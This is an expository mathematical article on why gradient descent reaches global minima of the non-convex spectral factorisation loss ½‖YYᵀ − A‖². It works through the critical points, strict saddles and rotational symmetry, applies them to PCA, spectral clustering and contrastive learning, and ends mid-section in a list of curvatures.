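# Gradient descent on non-convex spectral losses: why it reaches global solutions despite saddle points, and what overparameterised networks show

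## The loss, the algorithm and the two kinds of overparameterisation

A spectral loss is a function minimised by the leading eigenvectors of a matrix or of a linear operator, the equivalent of a matrix for functions. Statisticians use eigenvectors to compress data, and machine-learning researchers now train neural networks on spectral losses to find eigenvectors of matrices too large to store. The standard spectral loss is the squared error between a matrix A and a product YYᵀ in which Y has only a few columns. This loss is non-convex and has many saddle points, where the gradient is zero although lower values lie nearby. Gradient descent could in principle get stuck at any of them, but it reaches the global minimum from a random start. Mathematicians have proved most of the explanation for the matrix problem, while the evidence for networks is mostly experimental.

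### Eigenvectors and the loss that finds them

An eigenvector of a square matrix A is a nonzero vector v that A stretches without turning: Av = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. A symmetric n-by-n matrix has n real eigenvalues and a full set of n perpendicular eigenvectors of length one. With the eigenvalues in order from the largest, λ₁, to the smallest, λₙ, the matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

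A = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + λₙvₙvₙᵀ

The leading eigenvectors are the ones with the largest eigenvalues. A matrix is positive semidefinite when none of its eigenvalues is negative. Throughout, A is symmetric and positive semidefinite, Y has n rows and r columns, and the loss is

H(Y) = ½‖YYᵀ − A‖²

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. H therefore adds up the squared errors over all n² entries of A and halves the total. The product YYᵀ has rank at most r, so the loss measures how well r columns can reproduce the whole matrix.

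The Eckart–Young theorem gives the answer. Among all matrices of rank at most r, the closest to A is the sum above with only its first r terms. Erhard Schmidt proved a version for operators in 1907, Eckart and Young proved the matrix version in 1936, and Mirsky extended it in 1960 to every norm that rotations leave unchanged, a history that Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025) recount in *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*. Because A has no negative eigenvalues, the shortened sum is itself a product YYᵀ, and one minimiser of H is

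Y* = [√λ₁v₁, √λ₂v₂, …, √λᵣvᵣ]

with loss ½(λᵣ₊₁² + … + λₙ²), the part of A that r columns cannot reach. The best rank-r matrix is unique when there is an eigengap, meaning that λᵣ is strictly larger than λᵣ₊₁. A matrix with negative eigenvalues needs a shift first, since YYᵀ can never have any. Adding a large enough multiple of the identity matrix does this and leaves the eigenvectors alone.

The minimiser Y* is not unique. If O is an r-by-r orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection), then replacing Y* with Y*O leaves the product YYᵀ unchanged, because OOᵀ is the identity. The loss does determine the subspace that the leading eigenvectors span.

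For example, let A = diag(3, 2, 1), the 3-by-3 matrix with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let r = 2. The eigenvectors are the coordinate axes e₁, e₂ and e₃, and the eigengap is 2 − 1 = 1. One Y that minimises the loss has columns √3e₁ and √2e₂, which give YYᵀ = diag(3, 2, 0) and a loss of ½. Rotating this Y by 45 degrees gives the columns (1.22, 1, 0) and (−1.22, 1, 0). The loss is the same and both columns still lie in the plane of e₁ and e₂, but neither is an eigenvector of A.

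Diagonalising the small matrix YᵀY afterwards recovers the individual eigenvectors. Alternatively, the loss can be changed so that minimising it gives them directly. In *Operator SVD with Neural Networks via Nested Low-Rank Approximation*, Ryu, Xu and colleagues (2024) add up the loss for the first column alone, for the first two columns, and so on. When the leading eigenvalues are all different, only the unrotated solution minimises every term, up to the sign of each column.

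### Gradient descent, gradient flow and critical points

The gradient of H is the n-by-r matrix of its partial derivatives, and it points in the direction in which H rises fastest. To find it, add a small matrix D to Y. The product YYᵀ then changes by DYᵀ + YDᵀ, up to terms of second order. The error YYᵀ − A is symmetric, so the two halves of this change contribute equally, and the result is

∇H(Y) = 2(YYᵀ − A)Y

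Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step against the gradient, with a step size η:

Y ← Y − η∇H(Y) = Y + 2η(AY − YYᵀY)

The term AY pulls the columns towards the leading eigenvectors, because A stretches those directions most. The term YYᵀY limits growth, but only matters once Y is large. In the example, the first, second and third rows of Y hold the components along e₁, e₂ and e₃. While Y is tiny, a step with η = 0.05 multiplies these rows by about 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1, so over many steps the components along e₁ and e₂ outgrow those along e₃.

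As the step size shrinks to zero, the steps approach a smooth curve called the gradient flow, which obeys dY/dt = −∇H(Y). Flow is easier to analyse than descent because it cannot overshoot, and H never increases along it. Results about flow need extra work before they apply to an algorithm with finite steps. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) cites two results that show the difference. Mohammadi and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient flow on the rank-one problem reaches a minimiser from almost every starting point. Ye and Du proved in 2021 that gradient descent on the related problem with two separate factors succeeds with high probability in polynomial time. Their proof requires a starting point and a step size that both shrink polynomially as the matrices grow.

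A function is convex when the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. If a convex function has zero gradient at a point, that point is a global minimum. H is not convex, so a zero gradient does not guarantee a global minimum. H fails the definition because Y* and −Y* both have the lowest loss, while the zero matrix halfway between them has a higher one. In the example, the loss is ½ at Y* and −Y* and ½(9 + 4 + 1) = 7 at the zero matrix.

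A critical point is a point where the gradient is zero, and gradient descent that starts exactly there never moves. Some critical points of H are not minima. In the example, one such point has columns √3e₁ and e₃, which uses the wrong second eigenvector. The error YYᵀ − A is then diag(0, −2, 0). The second row of Y is zero, so the gradient is zero, but the loss is 2, four times the minimum. This point is a strict saddle, a critical point from which the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Here, tilting the second column slightly from e₃ towards e₂ lowers the loss. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (Chi, Lu and Chen, 2018) treats local maxima and strict saddles alike, since a minimising algorithm has to leave both.

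Papers on this loss differ by constant factors. Chi and her co-authors put ¼ in front of the squared norm, so their gradient for a single column x and a matrix M is (xxᵀ − M)x, without the factor of 2. Li, Sonthalia and García Trillos (2026), in *Spectral Neural Networks*, use both the plain squared norm and the version with ½. These constants change the gradients, curvatures and step sizes, but not the critical points or the signs of the curvature. Chi and her co-authors prove fast convergence near the optimum with the step size 1/(4.5λ₁). For H, the step size in the same theorem becomes 1/(9λ₁), because the gradient of H is twice as large.

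### Where the loss comes up

The oldest application is principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated variables with a few combinations that capture most of the variance. These principal components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, in order of decreasing eigenvalue. When A is the covariance matrix, minimising H finds the leading components up to rotation. *Multivariate Analysis of Functional Metagenomes* reports that it is not unusual for the first two components to capture over 95% of the variance.

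Graphs supply a second family of matrices. Suppose that a weight wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 measures the similarity of data points i and j. Let W be the matrix of these weights and D the diagonal matrix of degrees, where the degree of a point is the sum of its weights. The graph Laplacian is L = D − W, and von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, starts from the identity

fᵀLf = ½ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)²

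where the vector f assigns a number to each data point. The right-hand side is small only if strongly connected points get similar numbers, so eigenvectors of L with small eigenvalues vary slowly over the graph. If the graph falls into k separate pieces, the eigenvalue zero occurs exactly k times, and its eigenvectors mark out the pieces. Spectral clustering uses this by placing the first k eigenvectors side by side as columns. Row i of the resulting matrix becomes the new coordinates of point i, and a standard clustering algorithm does the rest.

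Spectral clustering needs the eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian, I − D^(−½)WD^(−½), with the smallest eigenvalues, whereas H gives those with the largest. Li and colleagues therefore take A = D^(−½)WD^(−½) + aI with a > 1. This A is (1 + a)I minus the normalised Laplacian, so its top eigenvectors are the ones clustering needs. Adding aI keeps every eigenvalue positive.

The third application brought the loss into deep learning. Contrastive learning trains a network on unlabelled images by making random altered copies of each image (crops, blurs, colour changes) and rewarding similar outputs for copies of the same image and dissimilar outputs for copies of different ones. HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, showed that a version of this procedure is matrix factorisation in disguise. They consider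 a graph whose vertices are all possible altered images. The weight w(x, x′) is the probability that one random natural image, altered twice independently, gives x and x′. The total weight at x, written w(x), is the probability of drawing x at all. The matrix to factorise has the entries

A(x, x′) = w(x, x′) / √(w(x)w(x′))

The next step is a change of variable. Write the row of Y that belongs to x as √w(x) · f(x), where f(x) is a vector of r numbers. Each squared entry of YYᵀ − A then expands into three terms:

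w(x, x′)²/(w(x)w(x′)) − 2w(x, x′) f(x)ᵀf(x′) + w(x)w(x′) (f(x)ᵀf(x′))²

The first term does not involve f and drops out of the minimisation. In the other two, the weights are probabilities, so summing over all x and x′ gives averages. The middle term averages over positive pairs (x, x⁺), which are two alterations of one image. The last averages over pairs (x, x⁻) that come from independently drawn images. Up to a constant, the squared error equals

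−2 E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²]

This is the spectral contrastive loss. It uses pairs of data points rather than a matrix, and f can be a network. On standard vision benchmarks, the features HaoChen and his co-authors obtained with it matched or beat those of several strong competing methods.

The rotation ambiguity does no harm in this setting because HaoChen and colleagues judge the features by training a linear classifier on them, and a linear classifier can undo any invertible matrix multiplied on the right. The ambiguity does matter for other purposes, such as discarding the less useful features. Varıcı and colleagues point out that contrastive methods recover only the span of the top eigenfunctions. The output therefore does not rank the features by importance.

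### Why train a network at all

A standard eigensolver works well for a matrix with up to a few thousand rows. But a full eigendecomposition of an n-by-n matrix takes on the order of n³ operations, and a dense matrix with a million rows has a trillion entries. Iterative eigensolvers avoid some of this computation and storage because they need only products of A with vectors. They still have to store the eigenvectors, however, and Ryu and colleagues note that even this takes too much memory for large problems. In the contrastive setting, eigensolvers are infeasible because the matrix would need a row for every possible altered image.

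Eigensolvers also have difficulty with new data, because they return a table with one row per data point and no rule for other points. A new point requires either a fresh computation or a separate extrapolation method. A network gives an output for any input, though the quality of that output depends on how well the network generalises.

The loss also suits network training because it is a sum over pairs of data points. For n points, ‖YYᵀ − A‖² is the sum over all pairs (i, j) of (Aᵢⱼ − f(xᵢ)ᵀf(xⱼ))². A random sample of pairs, called a minibatch, gives an estimate of the gradient that is correct on average, so training never needs the whole matrix at once. *Spectral Inference Networks* (2018) introduced an earlier method that approximates eigenfunctions with networks through a nested, two-level optimisation. According to Ryu and his co-authors, each iteration of that method requires a matrix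 decomposition, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of eigenfunctions, and the method must also store derivatives of the network's outputs. *Neural Eigenfunctions Are Structured Representation Learners* (2022) applied a later method to image data on the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both methods impose constraints to keep the learned functions orthogonal or normalised, which the squared-error loss doesn't need. When Ryu and his co-authors computed the states of a two-dimensional hydrogen atom, a problem with a known solution, their version of the loss outperformed both earlier methods by about an order of magnitude.

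A standard eigensolver is guaranteed to return the leading eigenvectors to a known accuracy, but nothing so far rules out gradient descent stopping at the wrong ones.

### Two problems and two meanings of one word

Li and his co-authors separate two optimisation problems that share the same loss. In the ambient problem the variable is the matrix Y, and gradient descent can change each entry independently. In the parameterised problem the variable is θ, the weights of a network. Row i of the matrix is the network's output for data point i, so the loss is H(Y_θ). All the rows depend on the same weights, so a step on the weights generally changes many rows at once. Non-convexity now comes from both the loss and the network, and a theorem about the ambient problem covers only non-convexity from the loss.

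The word "overparameterised" has a different meaning for each of these problems. For the matrix problem, it means that Y has more columns than the rank of the matrix to be recovered. In the running example Y has too few columns, since A has rank 3 and Y has two columns, so the loss cannot drop below ½. If the target were diag(3, 0, 0), one column would be enough and the other would be spare. A spare column slows convergence. Suppose that the first column is √3e₁ and the second is ye₂ for some small number y. The loss is then ½y⁴ and its slope is 2y³, which shrinks much faster than y does. Under gradient flow, y decays only like 1/(2√t), whereas an error in a column that the target needs decays exponentially near the optimum.

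A network is overparameterised when it has many more weights than output values to fit. Three data points with two outputs each give six output values, so a network with a thousand weights is overparameterised in this sense, whatever the rank of A. Extra width is supposed to help because a network with many weights can adjust its outputs almost independently, much as in the ambient problem.

Some papers contain both meanings of "overparameterised". *Convergence Rates of Factorized Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Asymmetric Matrix Sensing* (2026) uses the rank sense in its title, but its bibliography includes a paper on "over-parameterized deep relu networks", where the term refers to width. Li and his co-authors describe their matrix problem as underparameterised, since r is smaller than the rank of A, and their network as overparameterised. These descriptions are consistent, but they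 will seem contradictory to a reader who knows only one sense of the word. The terms "rank-overparameterised" and "wide" avoid this confusion.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting gradient descent to succeed on this loss, with or without a network, rests on four claims:

1. Every critical point of H that is not a global minimum is a strict saddle.
2. Gradient descent from a random start has probability zero of converging to a strict saddle.
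3. Passing close to a saddle usually costs only a short delay.
4. A wide network trained on the same loss inherits this behaviour.

The claims about strict saddles and random starts together imply that if gradient descent converges, it converges to a global minimum. They don't bound the time this takes, so the length of the delay needs a separate claim. The claim about networks matters most in practice, because a problem small enough to solve directly in Y is often small enough for an eigensolver.

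Support for the four claims is uneven. Li and his co-authors prove the first for positive definite A with an eigengap, and on that basis they "expect" a randomly initialised first-order method to approach the global minimiser. For networks, they report training runs on a small set of images and list convergence of the parameterised problem as an open question.

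## Critical points of the factorisation loss and why the bad ones are saddles

The first of the four claims is that every critical point of H is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. One short calculation gives all the critical points, and a second gives a direction in which the loss curves downwards at each one that is not a global minimum.

### Finding every critical point

The gradient 2(YYᵀ − A)Y is zero exactly when

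YYᵀY = AY

This equation mixes the columns of Y, and a rotation separates them. The r-by-r matrix YᵀY is symmetric, so some orthogonal matrix R makes RᵀYᵀYR diagonal, which means that the columns of YR are perpendicular to one another (some of them may be zero). The rotated matrix has the same product YYᵀ, so it has the same loss and solves the same equation. It is therefore enough to look at matrices whose columns y₁, …, yᵣ are already perpendicular. For such a matrix, column k of the equation reads

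Ayₖ = ‖yₖ‖²yₖ

Either yₖ is zero, or it is an eigenvector of A whose eigenvalue equals its own squared length. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ can therefore appear only with length √λ. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *The Global Optimization Geometry of Low-Rank Matrix Optimization*, use this column-by-column argument for rectangular matrices. For H it gives a recipe that produces every critical point and nothing else:

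1. Choose a set S of at most r perpendicular unit eigenvectors of A with positive eigenvalues.
2. Multiply each by the square root of its eigenvalue, make these vectors columns of Y, and fill any remaining columns with zeros.
3. Multiply the result on the right by any r-by-r orthogonal matrix.

At such a point YYᵀ is the sum of the terms λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ of A with i in S, so the loss is half the sum of the squares of the eigenvalues left out.

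In the running example, A = diag(3, 2, 1) and r = 2, there are seven ways to choose S: three pairs, three single eigenvectors and the empty set. For a 100-by-100 matrix with distinct positive eigenvalues and a Y with ten columns, there are about 19 trillion choices, only one of which minimises the loss. Each non-empty choice gives a whole family of matrices because of the rotation in the last step.

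Li, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Symmetry, Saddle Points, and Global Optimization Landscape of Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, use symmetry to find the critical points instead. Rotations change neither H nor the zero matrix, so they cannot change the gradient at the zero matrix either. Only a zero gradient is unchanged by every rotation, so the zero matrix is a critical point. Applying the same reasoning to smaller subspaces gives the other critical points.

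### Minima, strict saddles and flat saddles

A local minimum is a point with no lower value anywhere in some small neighbourhood. It is spurious if a lower value exists further away. A saddle is a critical point with both higher and lower values arbitrarily close to it. The usual way to tell these apart is by curvature, the second derivative of the function along a straight line through the point, with the direction scaled to length one. Three functions of two variables, each with a critical point at the origin, show the cases that matter:

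- x² + y² has a local minimum. The curvature is 2 in every direction.
- x² − y² has a strict saddle. The curvature is 2 along the x-axis and −2 along the y-axis.
- x² + y³ has a flat saddle, also called a non-strict saddle. The function falls when y becomes negative, but the curvature along the y-axis is 0 and no direction has negative curvature.

Gradient descent behaves very differently near the two saddles. On x² − y², the gradient flow converges to the origin only if it starts with y exactly zero. On x² + y³, the flow obeys dy/dt = −3y², so it converges to the origin from every start with y > 0, which is half the plane. *The Global Optimization Geometry of Shallow Linear Neural Networks* (Zhu, Soudry and colleagues, 2018) points out that first and second derivatives alone do little to distinguish a flat saddle from a local minimum.

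A loss has a benign landscape if all its local minima are global and all its other critical points are strict saddles. Authors define strict saddles slightly differently. Li, Lu and Wang (2019), in *Coordinate-wise descent methods for leading eigenvalue problem*, count any critical point with a direction of negative curvature, which includes most local maxima. Li, Lu and colleagues also require the loss to take higher values nearby, which excludes local maxima. This section uses the wider definition. The choice affects H because the zero matrix is a local maximum in the running example.

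### The second derivative of the loss

Let θ be an n-by-r matrix that gives a direction, and move from Y to Y + tθ. The product becomes

(Y + tθ)(Y + tθ)ᵀ = YYᵀ + t(Yθᵀ + θYᵀ) + t²θθᵀ

Subtracting A, taking half the squared norm and differentiating twice at t = 0 gives

‖Yθᵀ + θYᵀ‖² + 2⟨YYᵀ − A, θθᵀ⟩

where ⟨M, N⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of M and N. Li and colleagues use the same formula in *Spectral Neural Networks*. When θ has Frobenius norm one, it is the curvature of H in the direction θ.

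The first term is a squared norm, so any negative curvature must come from the second term, which compares YYᵀ with A along the columns of θ. At a critical point, the error YYᵀ − A is minus the sum of the pieces λᵢvᵢvᵢᵀ missing from YYᵀ. The obvious escape direction to try is one that brings a missing eigenvector into Y.

### Swapping in a missing eigenvector

Suppose that column k of Y is √λⱼvⱼ and that vᵢ is not in S. Let θ have vᵢ in column k and zeros elsewhere, so that moving along θ turns column k away from vⱼ and towards vᵢ. Then

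Yθᵀ + θYᵀ = √λⱼ(vⱼvᵢᵀ + vᵢvⱼᵀ)

and the squared norm of this matrix is 2λⱼ. Also θθᵀ = vᵢvᵢᵀ, and its product with the error is −λᵢ. The curvature is therefore

2(λⱼ − λᵢ)

The curvature is negative exactly when the missing eigenvector has a larger eigenvalue than the eigenvector in its place. If column k is empty, the first term vanishes and the curvature is −2λᵢ, which is negative for every missing eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue.

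These two rules prove the first claim. Let A be positive definite with an eigengap, and suppose S is not the set of the top r eigenvectors. If S has fewer than r members, then Y has an empty column (after rotation) and S lacks at least one of the top r eigenvectors. Moving the empty column towards that eigenvector gives curvature −2λᵣ or lower. If S has r members, it must contain some vⱼ with j > r and lack some vᵢ with i ≤ r, and moving from vⱼ towards vᵢ gives curvature −2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) or lower. Either way the point is a strict saddle. If S is the set of the top r eigenvectors, the point is a global minimum by the Eckart–Young theorem.

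Swaps and fills also account for all of the negative curvature. Any direction θ splits into a part along the eigenvectors in S and a part along the missing ones, and the two parts contribute to the second derivative separately. The part along S contributes only a squared norm. The part along the missing eigenvectors is a combination of swaps and fills, whose curvatures add up without cross terms. It is therefore possible to list the independent escape directions at every critical point of the running example:

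| Eigenvectors in S | Loss H | Moves with negative curvature | Number of moves | Lowest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | none | 0 | none below zero |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | swap 3 for 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 2.5 | fill with 2 or 3 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 and 3 | 4.5 | swap 2 or 3 for 1 | 2 | −4 |
| 2 | 5 | swap 2 for 1; fill with 1 or 3 | 3 | −6 |
| 3 | 6.5 | swap 3 for 1 or 2; fill with 1 or 2 | 4 | −6 |
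| none | 7 | fill either column with 1, 2 or 3 | 6 | −6 |

The second row is the point with columns √3e₁ and e₃. Its only escape direction adds a multiple t of e₂ to the second column. Along that line the loss is 2 − t² + ½t⁴, whose second derivative at t = 0 is −2, in agreement with the swap rule. The loss on this line falls only to 1.5, at t = 1, but a curved path reaches the minimum. On that path, the second column turns gradually from e₃ to e₂ while its length grows from 1 to √2, so that its squared length m always equals uᵀAu, where u is the unit vector along the column. The loss is then ½(5 − m²), which falls steadily from 2 to 0.5.

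The last row explains the earlier remark about the zero matrix. In the example, Y has six entries and the six fills are independent directions of negative curvature, so the zero matrix is a local maximum.

In the table, saddles with a higher loss have more escape directions. Baldi noticed this pattern in the late 1980s for the closely related loss of a linear neural network, and concluded that saddles with a lower loss are harder to escape. For H the pattern is only a tendency. With eigenvalues 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and two columns, the saddle that keeps the first and fifth eigenvectors has a loss of 14.5 and three escape directions, while the one that keeps the second and third has a loss of 52.5 and only two. The time gradient descent needs to leave a saddle also depends on how steep the escape directions are and where the descent starts.

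### Equal and nearly equal eigenvalues

When two eigenvalues are equal, their eigenvectors are not unique, and S can contain any perpendicular vectors from the shared eigenspace. This affects the argument only when λᵣ = λᵣ₊₁, so that the eigengap is zero. For example, when A = diag(2, 1, 1) and r = 2, every unit vector u in the plane of e₂ and e₃ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, and every Y with columns √2e₁ and u is a critical point with loss ½. Swapping u for the perpendicular vector in the same plane has curvature 2(1 − 1) = 0. All these points are global minima and turning u only leads from one to another, so the zero curvature does not make them flat saddles. The other critical points remain strict saddles. At the one with columns e₂ and e₃, for example, swapping either column for e₁ has curvature −2.

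The same reasoning works for any tie. If a critical point is not a global minimum, either some missing eigenvalue is strictly larger than an eigenvalue in S, or a column is empty and a positive eigenvalue is missing. Both cases give negative curvature. So the landscape of H is benign even without an eigengap, although several published theorems assume one. Guaranteeing a certain amount of curvature requires that assumption, since the general bound −2(λᵣ − λᵣ₊₁) becomes zero when the two eigenvalues are equal.

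Near-ties between eigenvalues are the more practical worry. In the graph application, Li and colleagues connect data points that lie within a small distance τ of each other. They show that the leading eigenvalues of their matrix are then all close to 1 + a, where a is the constant they add to make the matrix positive definite, and that any two differ only by order τ². Because τ has to shrink as the data set grows, the curvature at the lowest saddles shrinks too. Those saddles are still strict, but strictness alone is not enough to estimate how long gradient descent will spend near them.

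### Matrices with negative eigenvalues

Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues never appear in S, because the column equation Ayₖ = ‖yₖ‖²yₖ would then require a negative squared length. The swap and fill rules still hold, and filling an empty column with one of these eigenvectors has positive curvature. If A has at least r positive eigenvalues, the target of gradient descent is still the top r eigenvectors.

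If A has fewer than r positive eigenvalues, every critical point other than the global minima is still a strict saddle, but the global minima no longer give r eigenvectors. For A = diag(3, −1, −2) and r = 2, a minimiser has one column √3e₁ and one zero column, with a loss of 2.5, so it does not recover the second leading eigenvector, e₂. The upward shift described earlier prevents this.

Shifting the matrix downwards can remove saddles. Subtracting 1.5 times the identity from diag(3, 2, 1) leaves diag(1.5, 0.5, −0.5), and the third eigenvector no longer appears in any critical point. The seven kinds of critical point become four, and the saddle that kept e₁ and e₃ is gone. Li, Lu and Wang do this in one of their experiments with a single column. Their test matrix has 5,000 rows, a largest eigenvalue of 108 and all the others between 1 and 100. After they subtract 100 times the identity, only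 one eigenvalue is positive and the origin is the only saddle. In general the shift has to lie between λᵣ₊₁ and λᵣ, and we rarely know that range before solving the problem.

### Who proved what

The phrase "no spurious local minima" became common around 2016, but the idea is much older. *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (Baldi and Hornik, 1989) studies a linear network, which only multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn, and fully describes its squared-error loss in terms of principal components. The loss has a single minimum, up to changes of the weights that leave their product unchanged, and every other critical point is a saddle. When the targets equal the inputs, the network at the minimum projects the data onto its leading principal components, which is the problem H solves for a covariance matrix.

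According to Zhu, Soudry and colleagues, Baldi and Hornik's 1989 theorem assumes that the input and output data have full row rank, that there are no more outputs than inputs, and that a matrix built from the two has distinct eigenvalues. They add that Baldi and Hornik did not address the landscape around the saddles. This is perhaps a little harsh, since Baldi read the proof as one about directions of escape, but a direction in which the loss falls need not have negative curvature. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved under the same conditions that every saddle of a network with two weight matrices is strict, meaning that it has a direction of negative curvature. He also showed that linear networks with more layers can have saddles that are not strict, so the result depends on having only two factors. Zhu, Soudry and colleagues later dropped every condition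 except full row rank of the inputs.

Srebro and Jaakkola discussed the landscape of the matrix problem in 2003. Li, Lu and colleagues judged that this discussion lacked a rigorous analysis and published a full one in 2016. They use the loss ¼‖XXᵀ − M‖² and assume that M is positive semidefinite with rank exactly r, the number of columns of X. This simplifies the landscape because M has only r eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues, so the only choice of r of them is the right one, and every saddle has an empty column. Only fills arise, not swaps, and the bound on the curvature depends on λᵣ rather than on an eigengap.

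Ge, Jin and Zheng (2017), in *No Spurious Local Minima in Nonconvex Low Rank Problems*, found a proof for the same exact-rank case that skips the list of critical points. Let A = Y*Y*ᵀ and let Δ = Y − Y*R, where the orthogonal matrix R brings Y* as close to Y as possible. Write E for the error YYᵀ − A and B for YΔᵀ + ΔYᵀ. Multiplying out shows that E = B − ΔΔᵀ. The second derivative along Δ is then

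‖B‖² + 2⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ = ‖E‖² + 4⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ + ‖ΔΔᵀ‖²

The slope of H along Δ is ⟨E, B⟩. This is zero at a critical point, so ⟨E, ΔΔᵀ⟩ = −‖E‖², and the second derivative reduces to ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² − 3‖E‖². A separate inequality bounds ‖ΔΔᵀ‖² by 2‖E‖², so the second derivative is at most −‖E‖², which is negative unless Y reproduces A. The proof does not use eigenvectors, so it carries over to problems where only some measurements of A are available.

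It carries over less well to the spectral loss, where A usually has rank larger than r. For that case Ge and his co-authors require λᵣ to be at least 15 times λᵣ₊₁. The running example, where the ratio is 2, shows that Δ can fail as an escape direction. At the saddle with columns √3e₁ and e₃, the first column of Δ is zero and the second is e₃ − √2e₂. The two terms of the second derivative are 8 and −8, so the curvature along Δ is zero, although the swap direction at the same point has curvature −2. At any saddle that differs from the minimum by one swap, Δ is an escape direction only if the missing eigenvalue is more than twice the one that replaced it. The leading eigenvalues in the graph application are nearly equal, so the condition fails there by a wide margin, and the proof by swaps applies instead.

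Zhu, Li and colleagues studied rectangular matrices in the same year. They minimise ½‖UVᵀ − X‖² plus a penalty that keeps UᵀU close to VᵀV, and prove that the landscape is benign whether the rank of X is equal to, smaller than or larger than the number of columns in U and V. The last case resembles a spectral loss. It requires σᵣ > σᵣ₊₁, where the σ's are the singular values of X, and every saddle then has a direction with curvature at most −(σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁). This is half the bound for H, because a direction of length one is now split between U and V.

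Li, Lu and Wang gave the simplest proof for the spectral loss itself, in the case of a single column. They assume only that A is symmetric and that λ₁ is positive and greater than λ₂, so the other eigenvalues may be negative. Their loss omits the factor ½, so its curvature at the saddle √λv in the direction v₁ is 4(λ − λ₁), twice the value from the swap rule. With one column, the leading eigenvector is an escape direction at every saddle, including the origin. They needed the result for matrices from quantum physics whose size grows factorially with the number of electrons, where they wanted to update the vector one entry at a time.

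### Points close to a saddle

These arguments concern exact critical points, which gradient descent from a random start will practically never hit. It does meet points near them, where the gradient is small but not zero. Ge and colleagues therefore use a quantitative version of the strict saddle property with three positive thresholds. At every point, the gradient norm is at least the first threshold, some direction has curvature below minus the second, or the distance to a local minimum is at most the third. A loss with this property has no large regions that are nearly flat and far from a minimum.

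Li and colleagues' proof for H in *Spectral Neural Networks* is of this kind. They show that wherever the gradient is small and Y is not close to a minimiser, one of two directions has negative curvature. If the shortest column of Y (after rotation) is too short, the direction adds to it the unit vector a that maximises aᵀAa among those perpendicular to all the columns. At a saddle with r eigenvectors, this is the swap that replaces the smallest eigenvalue in S with the largest one missing from S. Otherwise, the direction lies along the line between Y and the nearest rotated copy of Y*, as Δ does.

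They consider only matrices Y of full column rank, so their theorem lists only the critical points with exactly r eigenvectors, which are three of the seven in the running example. The other four have an empty column and lie on the boundary of their space. They handle the points close to these four by using the direction that lengthens the weakest column. Requiring full column rank lets them treat all rotated copies of Y as a single point.

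## Rotational symmetry and convexity near the optimum

When Y has two or more columns, H is not strongly convex near a global minimum, because rotating any minimiser gives other minimisers arbitrarily close to it. If we treat all rotated copies of Y as a single point, H is strongly convex near the minimum, which guarantees fast convergence. The eigengap then determines the curvature in the flattest direction.

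### Why H is not convex beside its minimum

With one column and λ₁ > λ₂, the only minimisers are √λ₁v₁ and its negative, and H is convex near each of them. With more columns, rotating Y* gradually moves it through other minimisers. In the running example, where A = diag(3, 2, 1) and r = 2, the minimisers reached this way form a closed loop.

Take two points on the loop that differ by a rotation through an angle φ. The midpoint of the straight line between them is a point of the loop shrunk by the factor cos(φ/2), and the loss there is

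½ + 6.5 sin⁴(φ/2)

The loss is ½ at both ends of the line and rises above ½ between them. This happens however small φ is, so H is not convex on any neighbourhood of Y*.

The loop is the floor of a curved valley. At Y* the curvature along the floor is zero, and slightly inside the loop it is negative (about −0.1 at 0.99Y*). Standard convergence theorems for convex functions therefore do not apply, but gradient descent still converges here because the gradient pushes Y back to the valley floor and never along it.

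### The quotient space

Luo and García Trillos (2022), in *Nonconvex Matrix Factorization is Geodesically Convex*, got around this obstacle for matrices of rank exactly r by changing the space instead of the loss. Li and colleagues use the same construction, a quotient space, for the spectral loss. It has four ingredients:

1. **Points.** A point [Y] is the set of all matrices YO with O orthogonal. H has the same value on the whole set, so it is a function of [Y].
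2. **Distance.** The distance d([Y₁], [Y₂]) is the smallest value of ‖Y₂O − Y₁‖ over all orthogonal O. If Y₁ᵀY₂ has the singular value decomposition PΣQᵀ, the best O is QPᵀ.
3. **Directions.** A move of the form YΩ with Ωᵀ = −Ω only rotates Y and does not change [Y]. The directions that matter are the ones perpendicular to all such moves, which are the θ for which Yᵀθ is symmetric.
4. **Shortest paths.** Once the best rotation has lined up Y₂ with Y₁, the straight line between them gives the shortest path from [Y₁] to [Y₂].

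In the running example, Y has six entries, so it can move in six independent directions. One is a pure rotation, and the other five change [Y]. The distance from Y* to the saddle with columns √3e₁ and e₃ is √3, or about 1.73.

A function is geodesically convex on a region of this space if the region contains a shortest path between any two of its points and the function is convex along such paths. It is strongly convex if its curvature along these paths also stays above some positive number.

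Gradient descent needs no change to handle the rotational symmetry. Multiplying the gradient by Yᵀ gives 2Yᵀ(YYᵀ − A)Y, which is symmetric, so no part of a gradient step is a rotation. The gradient at YO is the gradient at Y multiplied by O, so two runs that start from rotated copies of the same matrix remain rotated copies of each other at every step. Li and colleagues conclude that ordinary gradient descent on Y is already gradient descent on the quotient space. The quotient space is needed only for proofs.

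### The eigengap and the local rate

The second derivative from the previous section gives the curvature at Y* in every direction:

- 0 for the r(r − 1)/2 rotations
- 4λᵢ for lengthening column i
- 2(λᵢ + λⱼ) for mixing columns i and j in the one way that is not a rotation
- 2(λⱼ − λᵢ) for tilting column j towards a missing eigenvector vᵢ

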